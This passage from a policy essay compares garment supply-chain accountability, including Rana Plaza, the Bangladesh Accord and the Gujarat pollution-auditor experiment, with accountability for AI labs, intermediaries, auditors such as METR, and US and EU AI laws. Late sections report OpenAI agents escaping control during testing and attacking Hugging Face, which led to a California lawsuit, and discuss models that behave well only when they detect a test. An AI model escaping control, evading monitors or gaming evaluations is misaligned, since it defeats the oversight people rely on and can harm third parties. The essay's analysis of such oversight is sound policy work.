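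Georgia Tech Scheller College of Business summarises research on 39 retailers with suppliers in Bangladesh, whose share prices fell on the day of the collapse and recovered the next day. This resembles the findings on pollution, where companies that harmed strangers lost little beyond their legal penalties. The clothing brands still changed their behaviour, perhaps because they feared a longer campaign or stricter laws, or because some of their managers were horrified. An event study can miss this kind of pressure, because a company that acts early and cheaply may never suffer the loss it was trying to avoid.

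### What changed for workers in Bangladesh

Conditions improved considerably. *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023) uses home interviews from six rounds of Bangladesh's national labour survey. It compares garment workers with other workers before and after the collapse, both in the districts that make most of the country's clothing exports and in other districts.

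An index combining several measures of working conditions rose by 0.80 standard deviations for garment workers in the exporting districts. *Does international scrutiny improve workplace safety in the manufacturing sector?* (Nagashima, 2024) lists sick leave, maternity leave, injuries, dangerous conditions and harassment among those measures. If working conditions follow a bell curve, a rise of that size would move an average job above about 79% of jobs. Wages also rose by about 10%.

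The wage result is less certain than the improvement in conditions. Bossavie and colleagues found that conditions had improved in both versions of their paper, but in the 2020 version, which used a different comparison group, they found that women's wages had fallen by 2016. The brands also weren't solely responsible for higher pay. After workers protested, the government raised the industry's minimum wage by 77% in December 2013, from 3,000 to 5,300 taka (about $68) a month.

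Because interviewers surveyed people at home, the survey should have reached workers at obscure subcontractors as well as at the large factories that supply famous brands. But the published average doesn't separate the two groups. If the worst subcontractors closed, the average would improve even without any change in conditions at the remaining factories. Bossavie and colleagues think that buyers became more reluctant to let their suppliers use small factories, so some workers at those factories may have lost their jobs instead of getting safer ones.

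The response to the disaster may have greatly reduced garment employment. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* (Grier, Mahmood and Powell, 2023) estimates that it left Bangladesh with 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3% fewer garment workers by 2017. These figures compare Bangladesh with a weighted combination of other places, chosen to represent Bangladesh without the disaster.

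The 28% is measured against the number of workers the industry would otherwise have had, so it doesn't mean that 28% of garment workers were sacked. Bossavie and colleagues' 2020 version describes only a short dip in garment employment, which had faded by 2015. Both accounts could be right if the industry stopped growing. For example, an industry that stays at 4 million workers when it would otherwise have reached about 5.6 million has 28% fewer, though it hasn't shrunk. Nobody can observe the missing growth, so the estimate depends on how well the comparison predicts it. Still, slower growth harms village women who would otherwise have got factory jobs, and no brand would face a campaign on their behalf.

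### Why the Accord had more force than a code of conduct

Before Rana Plaza, brands mostly relied on voluntary codes of conduct. A brand wrote rules for its suppliers and paid auditors to check compliance, but the auditors often missed serious dangers. If a supplier broke the rules, the brand could decide privately whether to act, and workers had no way to hold the brand to its own code.

In 2013, brands and unions signed the legally binding Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Brands committed to five years of safety inspections and repairs at their suppliers, and the unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke its promises. The Accord published inspection results for each factory, so campaigners, competitors and workers could see which buildings had problems. If a factory refused to make repairs after repeated warnings, the brands had to stop ordering from it.

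Brands' threat to stop buying from a factory was much stronger when they acted together. *Bangladesh's garment workers and the problem of unintended consequences*, by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, counts 220 companies in the Accord. Suppose a factory sells $10 million of clothes a year, with $1 million going to one brand and $6 million to other members. The brand alone could threaten 10% of the factory's sales, but the members together could threaten 70%. Acting together also gave a careful brand less reason to worry that its competitors would buy cheaper clothes from factories that had skipped the repairs.

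North American companies set up a separate agreement, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, with 29 members and weaker commitments. Both agreements left factories to pay for most of the safety work, while buyers kept pushing for lower prices. Some factories raised workers' production targets to cover the cost, and others closed.

Koenig and Poncet cite research showing that companies with larger sales and a multinational structure, which are more exposed to the public, were more likely to sign one of the two agreements. A factory that supplied only obscure companies could therefore avoid the inspections. But when a famous brand and an obscure one used the same factory, a wider emergency staircase protected everyone inside, including the workers sewing for the obscure brand. Model-level safeguards similarly protect the shoe shop's customers.

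### When buyers enforced the law

Bangladesh changed its labour law in 2013 to require safety committees of workers and managers, but many factories ignored the rule. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) tested whether foreign buyers could make their suppliers comply. The buyers were the 29 members of the Alliance, which included Walmart, Gap and Target, according to the International Growth Centre's *Improving labour standards*.

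The Alliance enforced the rule for six months at 41 of the experiment's 84 factories, chosen at random, and the rest served as the comparison group. Random selection makes this stronger evidence than the studies of Indonesia and Rana Plaza, because the two groups should have been similar at the start. In an earlier report on the experiment, Boudreau (2020) found that enforcement made factories more likely to follow the law and improved physical safety and awareness of safety. Enforcement did not significantly reduce efficiency, so the factories probably had little reason to cut jobs because of it.

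The benefits came from the better-managed factories. Badly managed factories did not become safer or comply better with the law, and their workers grew less satisfied with their jobs, perhaps because they had expected the committee to be able to fix problems.

All 84 factories supplied large foreign companies, so the experiment can't show whether the rule would have worked at factories without such customers. Factories in the comparison group were under the same law and had the same kind of buyers, but they complied less because the buyers weren't yet enforcing the rule. So a factory with only obscure customers would probably have had even less reason to set up a proper committee.

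An AI lab could make similar demands of the businesses that use its models. For instance, it could require toymakers to install a children's filter and cut off those that refused. Boudreau's results suggest that a competent toymaker would install a working filter, while a badly run one might install a filter that didn't work. The lab would therefore need to test the toys as well as get toymakers to promise to install the filter.

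### When the famous company is upstream

In clothing, the famous company is the one closer to the shopper, and its suppliers are obscure. In AI, the supplier is often the more famous company. OpenAI is far better known than FoloToy, and the shoe shop's customers have probably heard of Anthropic even if they don't know that its model is answering them. The table shows who would probably get the blame in each arrangement. Apart from the Kumma case, these are inferences from how the arrangements work.

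| Arrangement | Name on the product | Who probably gets the blame | What that company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A famous brand orders from an unknown factory | The brand's | The brand | Demand repairs or move its orders |
| A shop's chatbot runs on a famous lab's model without saying so | The shop's | The shop | Complain to its supplier or find another |
| An obscure toymaker advertises a famous lab's model | The toymaker's and the lab's | Both | The toymaker can change the toy, and the lab can change the model or cut off the toymaker |
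| A famous company sells another lab's model under its own name | The famous company's | The famous company | Add safeguards, press the lab or change labs |

Campaigners can put pressure on a famous brand more easily when the people harmed know it is involved. Garment workers know which labels they sew and can tell a union or a reporter. A person harmed by an AI model has usually encountered it through an intermediary and sees only that company's name. The clothing campaigns therefore probably make pressuring a lab look easier than it would be.

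If campaigners choose targets as they did in the 1990s, they will rarely pursue a small debt collector whose chatbot harasses people. They would be more interested if they could say that the chatbot ran on Claude or GPT-6. A lab that stays unnamed therefore avoids its share of the blame and may also keep the case out of the news.

A brand can take away a factory's income, while a lab can take away the model that makes an intermediary's product work. But a toymaker that loses access to a model, as FoloToy did, may be able to buy another lab's the same afternoon, whereas a factory that loses its largest customers can't replace them so quickly.

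If campaigners do embarrass a lab, the benefits could spread further than they did in clothing. Nike had to deal with its suppliers one factory at a time, and Indonesian factories outside the targeted districts raised wages less. One change to a model's training can reach every product that runs on it. The lab would have to supervise the companies that sell its model, as the Alliance supervised its suppliers, only for protections those companies have to add themselves, such as age checks.

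### Siri and Gemini

Apple's agreement with Google follows the pattern in clothing, where the famous brand sells a product that another company supplies. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new version of Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, runs on a custom Gemini model. Apple announced it in June 2026 for release later in the year. *Apple s'associe à Alphabet pour intégrer Gemini aux iPhone* (Joux, 2026) describes a white-label arrangement, and *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* (Lovejoy, 2026) distinguishes the product from its underlying models in its title.

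If Siri told someone to take a dangerous combination of pills, they would probably blame Apple, as shoppers blamed Nike for its suppliers' factories. Apple has a valuable brand to protect, and people can stop buying its phones. Its engineers can also test Gemini, the model behind Siri, much more thoroughly than the shoe shop could. Hiding the lab's name may do little harm here, because Apple has both the motive and the skill to press the lab for a safer model.

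But Google is much better known than a garment factory, and the press has widely reported its part in Siri. Journalists could name both companies on the day of a scandal without fingerprinting the model. Google would then face some public criticism in addition to whatever Apple demanded in private.

Apple may find it harder to pressure Google than Zara would a factory in Dhaka. Olson (2026) argues in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google* that Apple risks depending too heavily on a competitor and giving it leverage. The brands publicly named after the Rana Plaza collapse could move orders to three other countries, but only a few labs could supply a model good enough for Siri, and Apple would have to rebuild and retest the assistant before switching.

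Google also makes Android, the software on most phones that compete with the iPhone. Joux points out that the agreement puts Gemini on both kinds of phone. An iPhone owner who stopped trusting Siri might buy an Android phone and use Gemini again under Google's name. A garment factory gains nothing when shoppers abandon the brand it supplies, but Google could win some of the customers Apple loses. Google would still have good reasons to fix the model, since it could lose Apple's business and the same fault might appear in its own app.

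Even with two famous companies involved, it could be hard to work out which was at fault. Stan reports that Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, says Siri's data is never stored. That is good for privacy, but it means investigators might have only the user's record of a conversation. Asking Google's Gemini app the same question wouldn't settle the matter, because Siri uses a custom version of the model. Apple could blame the model, Google could blame Apple's instructions, and an outsider would struggle to prove either wrong.

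## Whether audits can stand in for public scrutiny

If a shopper can't tell which lab's model gave her bad advice, an inspector could examine the lab or the intermediary for her and publish the findings, or issue a certificate that business buyers insist on. A lab with a bad report would then lose customers even if end users never learned its name. However, the company under inspection usually chooses and pays the inspector, who may want to work for it again.

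### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). A court had made highly polluting factories hire private auditors, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence, and no auditor could inspect the same factory more than three years in a row.

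Factories paid about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about $800. So many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One kept the usual system and the other got a new one.

| | Usual system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
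|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About $480 | About $900 |
| Re-checks | None that auditors knew of | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year, when fees ranged from $700 to $1,050 |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |

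Staff from engineering colleges did the re-checks, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Even a modest number of re-checks makes habitual lying risky. If each plant has a 20% chance of a re-check, an auditor with 15 plants has a 96% chance of being re-checked at least once.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but re-checkers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

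Pollution also fell at the plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison plants. For one common measure of water pollution, that is a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre. Plants discharging without further treatment averaged 191 milligrams per litre at the time, against a limit of 30. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated drop.

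The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit.

The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The results might fade after two years if auditors and re-checkers learned to collude.

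The auditors in the experiment reported to a regulator that could shut a factory down, and the factories most at risk cleaned up. Public opinion played no obvious part. The experiment is therefore good evidence that honest audits help a regulator, but weaker evidence that certificates work when they depend on customers to punish a bad result.

### Auditors in supply chains

Brands that buy from distant factories depend on similar inspections. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021) describes an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits that checked whether nearly 6,000 suppliers followed codes of conduct. Auditors recorded fewer violations when they had less training or experience, when someone on the team had inspected that supplier before, when the team was all male, and when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer.

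Fewer recorded violations could reflect a better factory rather than a more lenient auditor. A well-run supplier may be more willing to pay for an audit, and a factory may have fixed its problems before the second visit. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2014), an earlier account of the research, treats the differences as a result of how strict the auditors were. The Gujarat experiment makes that interpretation more believable for the effect of payment, because the plants that kept paying their own auditors were chosen at random.

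A safety certificate can be badly misleading. In August 2012 the Italian company RINA certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, under SA8000, a standard for decent working conditions that includes fire safety. About three weeks later a fire killed more than 250 people there, many of them trapped by barred windows and locked exits. RINA had relied on a local partner's inspection. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of starting the fire, but a proper inspection should still have found the locked exits.

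The Peanut Corporation of America was closer to a lab behind a white-label product. It sold peanut paste to companies that made crackers, biscuits and ice cream, so few shoppers had heard of it. An auditor that the company paid rated its plant in Georgia "superior" in 2008. A salmonella outbreak traced to the company then killed nine people and made more than 700 ill. Kellogg had relied on such audits when buying paste from the company. Nestlé had sent its own inspectors to the company's plants years earlier and decided not to buy.

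Nestlé would have suffered if its food had made people ill, and it sent its own inspectors to the supplier. That gives some support to the optimistic view of business buyers, but only for buyers who inspect the supplier themselves. Kellogg also had a famous name to protect, but it accepted a rating that its supplier had paid for.

### What security and AI certificates cover

A software supplier that wants to sell chatbots to a bank often has to show a certificate or an auditor's report. The table describes the common ones.

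| Document | What the auditor examines | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | The design of a company's security controls on one date | Whether the controls keep working |
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether those controls worked over several months | Whether the chatbot's answers are safe or correct |
| ISO 27001 | How the company manages risks to its information | The same |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the company manages AI, including how it assesses effects on people | Whether a particular model behaves safely |

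SOC 2 is an American accounting standard, and the company being audited chooses much of what the audit covers. Security is compulsory, but other areas, such as privacy, are optional. A toymaker whose AI teddy bear told children where to find knives could still earn a clean SOC 2 report by keeping its customers' records secure.

SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits mostly address counterparty harm, such as a leak that exposes the files of the customer who asked for the report. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a company to consider how its AI could affect other people. The auditor checks that the company has a process for this, but doesn't test whether the model would help a fraudster. Anthropic obtained this certificate in January 2025. It is some evidence of how the company is organised, but little evidence of how Claude will treat a retailer's customers.

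Even the limited assurance in these documents depends on someone having done the checks. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for obtaining certificates, of faking much of the process by inventing evidence and writing conclusions for audit firms that approved reports without proper checks (DeepDelver 2026, *Delve*). According to *The Delve Scandal*, a post on the blog of the software vendor Captain Compliance, the accusations drew on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports.

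According to the blog, customers also paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for several certificates together, far less than specialist auditors charge. In Gujarat, a low price was a sign that auditors had skipped work, though software could also make an honest audit cheaper.

Delve disputes the accusations. According to Inc., the company attributes the similarities between its clients' reports to standard industry templates, and customers including Wispr Flow and 11x have announced moves to competitors. Captain Compliance reports that Delve has left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backed it. In late May, Chio (2026) still treated the matter as allegations in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*. The customers' departures show that they had lost confidence in Delve, but they don't prove that Delve had faked anything.

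If the certificates were false, Delve's customers could suffer more than Delve. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that legal liability may fall on the companies that relied on the certificates. The shoe shop would be in a similar position if it had chosen its chatbot supplier partly for a clean SOC 2 report. Its shoppers would still blame it for a leak, even though it could not easily have discovered that the report was worthless.

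### METR's review of Anthropic

Some outside evaluators examine the models themselves. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessments several times. The most relevant review covers the risk of misaligned behaviour.

Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026) in August and gave METR the internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on the internal version and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but removed nothing.

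The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic had shown that its safeguards or training worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

One reason for doubt in Anthropic's own report is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would be like a Gujarat factory that turned on its pollution filters only for the auditor's visit. Unannounced re-checks were useful there because the factories knew the audit date in advance. Evaluators can disguise a test of an AI model, but they can't be sure the model didn't recognise it.

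After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A business customer who read only the public report would therefore have thought too highly of the monitoring. The review corrected that impression without revealing the examples, which is the most useful thing an auditor can do for people who can't see inside a lab. But those people had to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

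The same report also covers customers' products in less detail than Anthropic's own use of its models. It argues that misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe through outside use than inside the company, and rates protection against the outside risk as only "somewhat likely" to work. Focusing on internal use may be right for catastrophes, but the report doesn't cover a debt collector's chatbot that harasses people, which is a much smaller and much more likely harm.

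METR's access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the misalignment review, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff could use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

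Greater access did not let METR publish everything it saw. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other labs. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that important evidence was missing.

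METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Business customers could learn from the review that an informed outsider had doubts, but they couldn't examine all the evidence to decide who was right.

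### How independent METR is

Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR received no pay for its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, so unlike the Gujarat auditors, it had no paying client to please.

However, METR (2026) based that assessment mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final wording.

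Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Anthropic can also withdraw any authority it has given METR.

METR's reviews are good evidence that it doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. METR called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate, which a Gujarat auditor who wanted more work from a client would have been unlikely to do. But Anthropic could tolerate that criticism because METR still agreed that the risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to sell.

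### What AI audits would need

The table compares the Gujarat reform with the AI arrangements on the features that seem to have mattered. The SOC 2 entries describe usual practice.

| | Gujarat's new system | METR and Anthropic | An intermediary's SOC 2 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The researchers, at random | Anthropic | The intermediary |
| Who pays? | A central fund | Nobody paid METR for the Mythos 5.1 assessment | The intermediary |
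| Does anyone check the auditor? | Yes, with surprise visits | Not routinely | Other accountants may review its files |
| Is there a clear limit to test against? | Yes, in law | No | For some controls, but not for the chatbot's answers |
| What can follow a bad result? | Closure or loss of power | Bad publicity and perhaps lost customers | Lost sales |

The lack of a clear limit is the hardest of these problems to fix. An engineer in Gujarat could compare a reading with a limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that labs don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Paying auditors from a central fund would make them more independent, but it wouldn't give them a way to measure that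 risk.

A second auditor could still help by examining the same confidential evidence and reaching its own conclusion. If METR and another evaluator disagreed about Anthropic's monitoring, customers would at least know the question was open. Anthropic has also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, but they would help in this way only if they assessed some of the same claims as METR.

Anthropic's customers don't have to act on a bad review, unlike the brands that signed the Bangladesh Accord. Reviews may still change what a lab publishes. After examining an earlier risk report, METR (2026) issued an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise its public report accordingly. Better documentation helps customers judge a lab, but it doesn't make the model safer by itself. Illinois will require independent audits of large labs from 2028.

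Ordinary harms in intermediaries' products are easier to audit. A tester can buy a talking toy without the toymaker's permission, ask it 100 questions about knives and medicines, and count the dangerous answers. PIRG did much the same with Kumma. This kind of audit would cover the filters and instructions that intermediaries add, which a review of the lab's model would miss.

Cloud companies could organise such tests on a larger scale. A 0.1% charge on Anthropic's marketplace sales in the first half of 2026 would have raised about $7.8 million, enough for 780 product tests at a hypothetical $10,000 each. The cloud company could assign testers at random and have a second team recheck one product in five. Outside testers often can't name the lab behind a product, but the cloud company knows which model each account uses, so the published results could name both.

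The cloud company would have to be willing to suspend products that failed an audit, even though it earns a commission on every sale. It would also need customers such as the shoe shop's software supplier to reveal who they supply.

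## What law adds where reputation does not reach

Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, and a cloud company can decline to test the products it hosts. A legal duty doesn't depend on either company's goodwill, and it can bind a lab even if buyers have never seen its name. How much a law helps depends on which company it makes responsible and how severe a harm must be before it applies.

### Three American state laws

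California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a lab to publish a report by the time it deploys a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's online collection of AI laws, a lab deploys a model when it lets outsiders use it, alter it or build it into their own products. Selling access through an API is therefore deployment, just as releasing an app is.

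If SB 53 had applied in April 2025, selling GPT-4.1 only to businesses would not have exempted OpenAI from publishing a report on it. OpenAI could still have skipped the report if training the model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but it hasn't published the number. A report might not have helped the shoe shop's supplier much, because the law doesn't require it to cover how often the model ignores a shop's instructions. It must cover such things as intended uses and restrictions, and large labs must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

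New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions. The table draws on New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the lab has reason to believe it happened | 72 hours, as in New York |
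| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Labs that face those penalties | Revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |

In all three states, a catastrophic risk means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping control. A debt collector's chatbot that harasses thousands of people falls far short of this definition.

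A lab keeps its legal duties when its model is sold through another company, but the intermediary takes on almost none. SB 53 counts the computing power that a company itself used, so a business that fine-tunes someone else's model would need to use 10²⁶ operations of its own to be covered. None of the state Acts discussed here requires a white-label product to identify its underlying model. New York and Illinois will publish lists of large labs, but not of the products that run on those labs' models.

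The Illinois audits fix part of the problem seen in Gujarat. The lab and its auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the lab still chooses and pays the auditor, and nobody has to re-check the work. The auditor examines whether the lab complied with its legal duties. One of those duties is to follow its own safety framework, and a lab could satisfy it by writing an undemanding framework. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy, so a software supplier could at least read those before choosing a model.

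### Europe's rules for labs and for companies that modify models

The EU's AI Act applies its duties for general-purpose models no matter how the lab supplies them. A lab must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. This should help the software supplier understand the model a little better. But the supplier doesn't have to report back on what its shops are doing, so the requirement doesn't help the lab learn how its model is used.

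The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses a systemic risk. The lab must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents without undue delay. A single death, or serious harm to one person's health, can count as a serious incident. Labs that sign the accompanying code of practice promise a first report within 10 days of learning that their model was involved in a death, or 15 days for serious harm to health. The European Commission can fine a lab up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

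Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model takes on a lab's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The company has to document its own changes but not the whole model. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Commission expected few companies to reach the threshold at first. A company below the threshold that sells a chatbot must still make sure users know they are talking to an AI, but it doesn't have to tell them which lab made the model.

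### Who answers for a fine-tuned product

Suppose a ten-person company sells a cleaning-advice assistant under its own name. The lab's model kept refusing ordinary questions about bleach, so the company fine-tuned it to answer more freely. The lab used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train the model. The company used 10²¹ to fine-tune it, or 0.0005% as many, which is far below both the Californian and the European thresholds.

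In one version of the story, the assistant tells a woman to mix bleach with a limescale remover, and the gas puts her in hospital. In the other, it gives someone expert help with a chemical weapon that kills 60 people. The table shows how each law would probably apply to both cases if they happened where it was in force.

| | One woman in hospital | Sixty people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Must the lab report it in the three states? | No | Yes, once it knows |
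| Must the lab report it in the EU? | Probably, once it knows | Yes, once it knows |
| Must the small company report it under these AI laws? | No | No |
| Whom can victims sue in the EU? | The company, and the lab if its model was defective | The same |
| Whom can victims sue in the US? | Either, under ordinary state law, with uncertain results | The same |

Only the lab has a duty to report an incident, but it may be the last to hear about it. Its deadline starts when it learns of the incident, and the state laws don't require the small company to tell the lab. Members of the public can report incidents to the states directly, but a victim's family may not know that a frontier model was involved. The lab could also argue that the retrained version was no longer its model, and the state laws don't clearly settle whether it was.

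The woman could seek compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product even when people only use it online. She could sue the small company without proving that it was careless, and she could also sue the lab as the maker of a defective component. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI* that courts must judge defects in light of reasonably foreseeable use. Asking a cleaning assistant about bleach is an obviously foreseeable use.

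The lab would reply that its model refused such requests until the company trained the refusals away. A component maker can escape liability if the fault lay in the design of the finished product. Somebody would have to test the lab's claim by putting the woman's question to the original model, but she wouldn't have to gather all the evidence herself. Courts can order companies to hand over evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. If both companies are liable, she can collect the full amount from either.

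The Directive also protects bystanders, whose injuries cost companies least in the share-price studies. If the gas had harmed a neighbour, he could claim too. But the Directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses, so the shopper with the boots and the pensioner who lost her savings would have to rely on other laws.

In the United States, the New York and Illinois Acts give victims no right to sue over violations, though they leave other law in place. The New York Act also preserves a lab's right to argue that someone else was responsible. People are already bringing AI cases under older doctrines, and Blycha and colleagues mention two that bear on intermediaries. In Canada, a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which suggests that a shop could be held responsible if its chatbot invents a returns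 policy. In California, a federal court allowed a claim that Workday, whose AI screened job applicants, had acted as the employer's agent. That at least lets a claimant pursue the supplier behind the company she dealt with.

Florida's attorney general is testing whether similar doctrines apply to an AI lab. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state's June lawsuit includes claims for negligence and strict liability. But the suit concerns ChatGPT, OpenAI's own product, so OpenAI can't argue that it only supplied the model.

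### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and did not learn it had lost control until Hugging Face reported the attack days later. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading customers and the public about how carefully it ran such tests.

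The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Both are much broader than SB 53. An attack that injured nobody fits poorly into SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, unless the models deceived OpenAI's monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. The total penalty would depend far more on how the court counts violations than on the rate. It would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 escapes as 80 violations, and $5 billion if it counted a million misled Californians.

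Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major lab had identified. The spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. The case was a week old and the allegations were untested when The News International covered it on November 23 in *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The suit concerns OpenAI's internal testing, so a ruling may do little to settle who is responsible for a white-label product.

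### How lawsuits inform buyers

The legal scholar Roy Shapira argues in *Law and Reputation* (2020) that litigation affects a company's reputation by producing information, apart from any damages the company pays. Outsiders who hear about an accident can't tell whether the company was unlucky or careless. Internal documents and testimony from a lawsuit can show what managers knew and when. Journalists then report this to customers who would never read a court file.

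The California case has already worked this way. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. A bank deciding whether to let OpenAI's agents into its network would want to know about the other 50 or so. No customer had to pay for that investigation or threaten to leave. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, too, a court order described how little Anthropic could see of the military's use of Claude.

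However, a complaint is one side's account and can damage a company that later wins. Investigators may also get less than they ask for. California served a subpoena on September 30, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint describes the response as mostly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If the parties settle early, outsiders may never see the rest.

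The incident reports required by the three states will affect labs' reputations much less, because they are exempt from public records laws. The states will publish anonymised yearly summaries that combine the reports, beginning with California's in 2027. A buyer might learn that there were six serious incidents but not whether any involved the lab whose model its supplier sells. Secrecy keeps attackers from seeing weaknesses that a report could describe, and labs may be more candid in private, but it also means that the reports mainly help governments.

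### The case for heavier penalties

Armour and colleagues wanted larger fines where markets punish a company least, and a simple formula shows why. To make a lab bear the full expected cost of a harm, the fine has to make up for the times it isn't caught and for whatever it doesn't lose in business:

**Fine needed = harm ÷ chance of being caught − reputational loss if caught**

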